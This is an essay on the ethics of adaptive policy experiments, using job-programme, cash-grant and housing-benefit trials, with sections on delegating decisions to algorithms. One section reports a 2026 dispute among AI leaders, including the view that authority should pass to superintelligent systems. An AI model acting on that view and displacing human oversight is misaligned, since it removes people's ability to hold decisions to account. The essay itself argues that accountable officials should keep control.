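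Now suppose the service publishes only a recommendation. It always recommends B if A's rate is 10 percent, and does so slightly less than half the time if A's rate is 40 percent. A jobseeker who hears "choose B" can work out that A's expected rate is just under 20 percent, so it makes sense to follow the advice. The chance that the next person tries B rises to almost 75 percent.

Slivkins also hides a small share of exploratory recommendations among ordinary ones when results are noisy. If the service published everything, the chance that nobody ever tried B would be at least the difference between the two expected rates.

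The obvious objection is that the service manipulates people. If it recommends B when A's rate is 40 percent, it sends someone to a programme that it expects to work half as often as A, and the person agrees only because the service has hidden A's rate. In the model, people know the recommendation rule and do at least as well on average by following it, so the service need not lie about its method. But this works only if people reason like good statisticians and trust the service to keep to its rule.

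The method may be tolerable for traffic routes, where a mistake delays someone by a few minutes. For jobs or medical care, it takes away information people need to refuse a worse option. The law may also require a public agency to release its results, and the method would then stop working.

### Paying people to take part

Paying people can encourage them to explore without hiding anything from them. Baek and Farias cite work by Frazier and colleagues on paying people to try uncertain options. If a job is worth $10,000 to someone and A lowers their chance of getting one by five percentage points, their expected loss is $500. A service could offer that amount to volunteers for A, or pay it afterwards to everyone it assigned to A.

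In the trial with 1,000 people per programme, paying everyone in A $500 would cost $500,000. If the trial led the service to give B instead of A to the 98,000 people who came later, they would gain about 4,900 jobs, worth $49 million. Those gains could easily fund the compensation. But the service can't tell which 50 of the 1,000 people in A would have found work under B, so those 50 would get the same $500 as everyone else, despite missing out on jobs worth $10,000 each.

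An advance offer of payment would draw mainly poor people. Someone who needs $500 for rent may accept a risk that a wealthier person would refuse, so the risks of exploration would fall on the people least able to recover from a bad result. The volunteers might also respond differently from everyone else, which would make the results less useful. Refusing to pay would not protect poor people, because many public programmes serve mostly the poor, who would then bear the same risk without compensation.

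A safer approach is to pay everyone in the trial the same amount and to offer only programmes that would be acceptable without the money. Equal payment also avoids biasing the comparison. Cash alone raised employment among Syrians in Jordan, so paying only people in programme A could make A look better than it is. After measuring outcomes, the agency could compensate people in the worse programme or offer them the better one, although some losses can't be undone.

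## Should an optimising system impose exploration costs on citizens?

Performance floors, budgets and compensation can reduce what people lose in an experiment, but a government still needs a reason to impose the remaining loss. In the employment example, a trial with 1,000 people in each programme produces 50 fewer jobs than giving all 2,000 the better one. Without a trial, the service might put the other 98,000 people in the worse programme, and 4,900 fewer of them would find jobs. People who accept both figures can still disagree about the trial, because the people who lose the 50 jobs are different from those who gain the 4,900.

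### The expected-welfare argument

A utilitarian thinks the right choice is the one with the greatest expected total well-being, whoever receives it. Suppose officials agree with the experts in the equipoise example, who gave programme B a 70 percent chance of being five percentage points better than A and a 30 percent chance of being five points worse. Without a trial, officials will give everyone B. A trial that puts 1,000 people in A lowers their chance of a job by an expected two points each, which means 20 fewer jobs, but it will almost always show officials if B is worse. That raises each later person's chance of a job by an average of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, or 1.48 after allowing for the small risk that the trial picks the wrong programme.

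The expected loss to trial participants is 20 jobs, however many people come after them. The gain to later users therefore matches that loss once there are about 1,350 of them. With 98,000 later users, the gain is about 1,450 jobs. If the service sees 100,000 people a year and keeps the chosen programme for ten years, the gain is about 14,800 jobs, provided the result stays true for that long.

A larger population also justifies a larger trial, though not in proportion. Under the test-and-roll formula, increasing the population from 100,000 to a million raises the best trial size from about 1,100 people per programme to about 1,700, so the share of the population in the trial falls from 2.2 percent to about 0.3 percent.

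Skipping a trial is risky too. A service that gives everyone A is in effect experimenting on the whole population without learning whether B is better. A post on the website of Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015) argues that running an experiment without consent can be more ethical than following a hunch and imposing one option on everyone. It calls the opposite reaction the "A/B illusion", in which people notice risk and unequal power in an experiment but overlook them when powerful people impose an untested innovation.

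This comparison is right about risk but leaves out motive. A trial that puts people in A when B seems best does so to gain information. Officials who give everyone B because it seems best may be wrong, but they are not giving anyone a programme for that reason.

The expected-welfare argument also sets no limit on what one person may lose. Suppose a government stops housing benefit for 1,000 families as an experiment, and ten of them lose their homes. The results show how to save each of ten million taxpayers $5 a year. If losing a home counts as a $500,000 loss, the harm is $5 million and the first year's gain is $50 million. With 100 million taxpayers, that gain would exceed the harm even if almost 1,000 families lost their homes. Giving more weight to poor families' losses changes these numbers, but enough taxpayers could always outweigh them. The large population that makes exploration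 worthwhile therefore also increases the harm that the argument can justify.

### When some people lose and others gain

Someone may sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Critics of utilitarianism object that it treats a whole society like that one patient, an objection they call the separateness of persons. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates it with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A utilitarian must let Ann die if enough people would be spared a headache.

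The objection is much stronger against the housing trial than against the job trial. In the housing trial, taxpayers gain $5 each while a few families lose their homes, whereas the jobseekers on both sides of the job trial stand to gain or lose a job. The philosopher Tomi Francis works with a view called partial aggregation, under which many somewhat smaller harms can outweigh a serious one, but no number of trivial harms can. On that view, 4,900 jobs can outweigh 50, but no number of $5 savings can outweigh the loss of a home.

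Another objection comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should use a person merely as a means. The objection is weak at the start of a trial if officials have no reason to prefer either programme, because each jobseeker gets a programme the service might have chosen for them anyway. It is stronger later if the service keeps assigning people to A to confirm a result that already favours B, because the service is then choosing A for those people only to learn from them.

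However, governments often require people to do things for others' benefit, such as serving on a jury. A random tax audit uses an honest taxpayer to gather information, but few people would say this violates the taxpayer's dignity if it takes an afternoon and everyone is equally likely to be selected. Anyone who raises the objection therefore has to explain which burdens people can reasonably refuse.

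Exploration also burdens present people for the benefit of future ones, which Raghavan and colleagues describe as a burden that future users impose on the current one. One reply is that today's jobseekers owe something in return because they benefit from what the service learned from earlier ones. But this argument doesn't apply to people in a new programme, who have no predecessors, and it cannot justify a heavier burden than earlier participants bore.

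Exploring at the same rate for everyone can still affect people unequally. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) finds that in recommender systems, the same pressure to try new items harms some users more than others. Missing out on a job is likewise worse for someone with no savings. Yet according to *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022), most research on fairness in bandit algorithms is about whether the algorithm is fair to the arms (the options it chooses between), and much less is about the people who bear the burden of exploration.

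### Judged beforehand and judged afterwards

Contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, offers a way to decide which burdens people can refuse. According to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019), the theory holds that an action is wrong if it is forbidden by the principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally, so taxpayers cannot combine their complaints about paying $5 each. The principle to adopt is the one that makes the strongest individual complaint as weak as possible.

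Contractualists disagree about when to measure complaints. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before the outcome is known, while ex post contractualists look at what eventually happens to people. Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), illustrates the difference with a virus that will kill a million children unless the government produces one of two vaccines:

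- **Vaccine 1** saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- **Vaccine 2** gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying.

Rüger puts numbers on Frick's argument. If full health scores 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, each child can expect 8 from Vaccine 1 and 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 from Vaccine 2. Someone who cared only about one child would choose Vaccine 2, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. The government could tell every family, including the bereaved, that it did what was best for their child given what it knew. But about 1,000 children die under Vaccine 2, and judged afterwards, each has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg would have under Vaccine 1. The ex post view therefore favours Vaccine 1, a conclusion many people find hard to accept.

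The ex ante view also has a difficulty, because it might justify forced medical experiments. Suikkanen describes a rule that Scanlon considered, under which the state randomly picks a few people for painful and dangerous experiments against their will. Everyone might expect to gain from this rule, because medicine would advance and each person would probably escape selection. Frick answers with a decomposition test, which requires each step of a procedure to be justifiable to each person at the time of that step. Drawing the names may pass the test, but forcing the chosen people into the experiment does not.

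Rüger objects that the ex ante view still gives too much weight to ignorance. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is too weak to stop a bullet. You must choose between letting him kill the person in the weak box and letting him fire at the other 25, who would survive with a disfigurement that lowers their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 10 × 25/26 = 9.62 if you let one person die and (25 × 9.5 + 10)/26 = 9.52 if you do not. The ex ante view then favours letting one person die, although the only change is that nobody can see who it will be.

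This problem matters for governments because an agency that never checks which groups do badly in an experiment can describe every harm as a small risk shared by all. Frick excuses ignorance only when finding out would take more resources than anyone could reasonably expect. An agency running a contextual bandit already has the data, so it could seldom use that excuse.

The job trial raises the same questions of timing. Suppose again that officials are 70 percent confident in B. The table shows the strongest complaint against each option, measured in percentage points of a person's expected chance of getting a job.

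| What people know | Complaint against the trial | Complaint against giving everyone B |
|---|---|---|
| Not their place in the queue | None | 1.43, from everyone |
| Their place in the queue | 1.00, from the first 2,000 people | 1.48, from the later 98,000 |
| Which programme they got | 2.00, from the 1,000 people in A | 1.48, from the later 98,000 |

Until the computer assigns people, the complaint against the trial is the smaller one. After that, a person assigned to A has the strongest complaint. Frick's decomposition test applies at the moment of assignment, when the case against the trial is even stronger, because one person's result improves any later jobseeker's chances by only a tiny fraction of a point. A government that applied the test strictly could randomise when neither programme looked better, but it could never impose an exploration cost. Most adaptive algorithms would fail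 the test, since they deliberately assign some people to options that look worse so far.

Applying the test to every step seems too strict, because it would also rule out random tax audits. It makes more sense to apply the test to the rule as a whole when burdens are small, and to each step when a burden is serious.

Judging by final outcomes does not clearly rule out the job trial either. Someone who is out of work because of the trial has lost no more than someone who is out of work because there was no trial. When individual complaints are equal, Scanlon lets the number of people affected break the tie, although Suikkanen notes that other philosophers dispute Scanlon's argument. But Zameska, in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that contractualists should give priority to people they know exist over people who may not. If one programme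 is better, a trial is certain to put someone in the worse one, whereas without a trial, later jobseekers lose out only if officials guess wrong. On that view, trial participants' complaints take priority, even though nobody can identify the 50 who would have found work in the other programme.

Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they face. Future jobseekers could then object to the risk of getting stuck with the wrong programme. Ordinary people also seem to consider both risks and outcomes. In a laboratory experiment by Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, the most common pattern was to choose the fair lottery beforehand and switch to the fair outcome afterwards. Citizens might similarly approve a trial when the government announces it and object once they know who lost. Their prior approval is therefore weak evidence that they will find the trial fair afterwards.

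### What changes when a machine decides

Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, were among the first to ask about the ethics of AI systems that run experiments by themselves. They consider the question urgent because such systems may affect services that large populations depend on, such as transport and healthcare. In their view, the risks had received too little attention, and some common safeguards might not work against them. Their talk used three principles: protecting people's autonomy, minimising their risk and distributing risk fairly. Picard traces these principles to the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics, which calls them respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

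Consent is one safeguard that is hard to apply. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a system that explores and exploits different responses to abuse on a social network. Its developers could not know in advance whom the system would flag, so getting consent would have meant asking every user, or asking each flagged user at the moment of action. They worried that people who knew about the study would behave differently and that those who agreed would be unrepresentative. The expected-welfare argument was therefore already being used to defend a system that people had not agreed to join: its developers said it aims to reduce harm across the platform, even though some individual decisions will be wrong.

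Mistakes are worse when one system places all 100,000 jobseekers, because a single error can affect everyone and there are no results from a different approach to compare. A hundred caseworkers will make different mistakes, and comparing their results may reveal some of them.

A system can also keep experimenting long after it has learned the answer. Over ten years and a million people, the epsilon-greedy rule with a fixed exploration rate of 10 percent would lose about 2,500 jobs, compared with 50 in the trial. Even a utilitarian should object to this if conditions are stable, because the extra data change nothing. Some continued exploration is useful when conditions change, but someone still has to decide that it is worth the loss. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) argues that experiments that never stop exploring need the same protections as ordinary trials, including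 informed consent and an acceptable balance of risk and benefit for every arm.

Individual assignments are also harder to explain. Picard points out that an ordinary randomised trial is a very simple algorithm, with one instruction and one draw per person. An adaptive experiment transfers more of the decision from the researcher to the algorithm, and its rule depends on everyone's earlier results. A jobseeker assigned to programme A cannot tell whether A had the best expected result or the system was collecting more data on it. The agency could fix this by recording, at the time of each assignment, the person's odds of being placed in each programme and each programme's expected result. If the estimated chance of success was 25 percent in B and 21 percent in A, the exploration cost of sending someone to A was four percentage points. Adding up these costs would give the public a running total,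 which is more information than most human decisions provide.

Errors in the reward are more dangerous. Suppose the service counts everyone who stops claiming benefits as a success. Under B, 25 percent of people find work and another 3 percent give up their claims without a job, so B scores 28 percent. Under a programme with much stricter paperwork, 20 percent find work and 12 percent give up, so it scores 32 percent. An algorithm that estimates these scores accurately will choose the stricter programme. If it assigns the next 98,000 people to that programme, 4,900 fewer of them will find work than under B, which is as many jobs as the original trial was supposed to save. More exploration would not help, because it would only make the algorithm more likely to choose the stricter programme.

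### Who sets the objective, the exploration rate and the stopping point?

The case for delegating these choices to a formal system rests partly on weaknesses in how officials make them now. Environmental inspectors, for example, may choose sites by combining random sampling with intuition, and Henderson and colleagues point out that such informal methods often favour the status quo. Officials may also have reasons to avoid learning that a favourite programme does not work. A formal system produces data that an inspector general can use to find biases and adjust the service.

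Henderson and colleagues also think learning systems could ease a disagreement about impact assessments. Some people want agencies to assess an algorithm before using it, to prevent avoidable harm. Others want agencies to assess it afterwards, when there is evidence. A system that starts small and assigns some people at random can provide evidence while few people are exposed, and the agency can then expand, change or stop it.

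A supporter of delegation could add that, once officials have set an objective, the best exploration rate can be calculated, and that officials who overrule the calculation on a hunch will leave more people out of work.

The best size for a trial depends on how much weight participants' losses are given. The test-and-roll formula treats a job lost in the trial and a job lost afterwards as equally bad, which gives a best size of about 1,100 people per programme and an expected total loss of 67 jobs. If officials think the government has a special responsibility for people it experiments on, and count each job lost in the trial as heavily as ten lost afterwards, the best size falls to about 550 people per programme. Expected losses in the trial fall from about 55 jobs to 28, but the expected total rises to about 143 because a smaller trial is more likely to pick the wrong programme.

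Someone who cares only about total jobs would call this an error because it results in 76 fewer jobs, but someone who accepts the special responsibility would consider that loss fair. More computing power cannot settle the disagreement, and a system that sets its own exploration rate will be acting on one of these views. The stopping point raises the same issue, because it depends on how much further loss the agency will accept for more certainty.

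These choices should therefore belong to officials whom courts, legislators and voters can hold to account. People who lose out are entitled to an explanation from someone who could have decided otherwise and who may lose office over it. Officials should choose the outcome and the weights, approve every arm, limit the loss to each person and in total, and set an end date. They need to understand what they are approving, because otherwise their authority is only formal. Within the limits they set, a system can assign people and lower the exploration rate as evidence builds up. It can also advise on the limits, for instance by showing that the expected loss would be 143 jobs with 550 people per programme and 67 with 1,100.

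### The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI company leaders publicly debated a much larger version of this question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare the handover to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once statistics show the cars are safer.

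Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and in a 2024 essay he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

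Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to AI* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he distinguished governing from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thought more autonomy was often desirable and would save lives. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. His post did not address his earlier remarks, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), and Axios stood by its report.

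Altman's and Amodei's stated positions are close. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". They disagree mostly about when carrying out a task becomes governing.

An adaptive policy experiment falls on the boundary between performing a task and governing. Placing one jobseeker looks like a task, while choosing what counts as success is plainly governing. The exploration rate determines how many citizens get a policy that the government believes is worse for them. Although it looks like a technical setting, Amodei's distinction puts it on the governing side whenever the possible loss is serious.

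The comparison with self-driving cars works less well for public policy. Almost everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, so statistics can show which driver is safer. Placing more people in work does not show that a system is better at weighing jobs against wages, or at deciding how much today's jobseekers may lose to benefit future ones. Evidence that the system sets better policies would also have to come from trying them on people, so someone would need to authorise that experiment before the evidence existed.

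### Reminders, grants and withdrawals

How much to delegate depends on what participants can lose. The table compares three policies that an employment or benefits agency might test.

| Policy | Likely worst loss | Expected-welfare verdict | Contractualist verdict | What a system could decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder messages | A missed appointment | Explore, even for a small improvement | Nobody has a serious complaint | Assignments and the exploration rate, up to a cap |
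| Cash grants | Going without useful help | Explore if many people will benefit later | Acceptable while the effect is uncertain and nobody has a prior right to a grant | Assignments, with minimum shares and an end date set by officials |
| Withdrawal of a benefit | A home or medical care | Explore if the savings are large enough | Not acceptable if people need the benefit and others gain little | Nothing |

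Reminder messages are the easiest case when a missed appointment has no serious consequences. If the worst message lowers attendance by five percentage points and 1,000 people receive it, about 50 more will miss an appointment. That hardly matters if staff can rebook them. But if the agency suspends benefits after a missed appointment, those 50 people could be unable to pay their rent, so the agency should waive the penalty during the experiment.

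Cash grants are harder to judge because the loss depends on what people would otherwise have received. If the budget covers 1,000 grants for 4,000 people, exploration changes who gets a grant but not how many are given. An algorithm rewarded for employment may give the money to people who are close to finding work, although others need it more. Officials therefore have to decide how much need should count. Once the government has evidence that grants work and can afford them for everyone, it no longer has a good reason to withhold them to collect more data.

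**Withdrawing a benefit** divides the views most. In the housing example, each of the 1,000 families has a 1 percent chance of losing a home, an expected loss of $5,000, while each taxpayer gains $5 a year. Contractualists would reject the trial whether they judge it beforehand or afterwards. It would look acceptable beforehand only to people who ignored that the risk falls on the families receiving the benefit. An algorithm could wrongly favour withdrawal because the savings appear immediately while evictions may take months.

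A trial that withdraws a benefit is easier to defend if a legislature has already decided to end that benefit for everyone. Starting with 1,000 families would expose fewer people to harm at first, and legislators might change their minds after seeing the results. The families could still object that the law itself takes away something they are owed, and the legislature would have to answer them. It should also decide which families go first and what help they receive if they are about to lose their homes.
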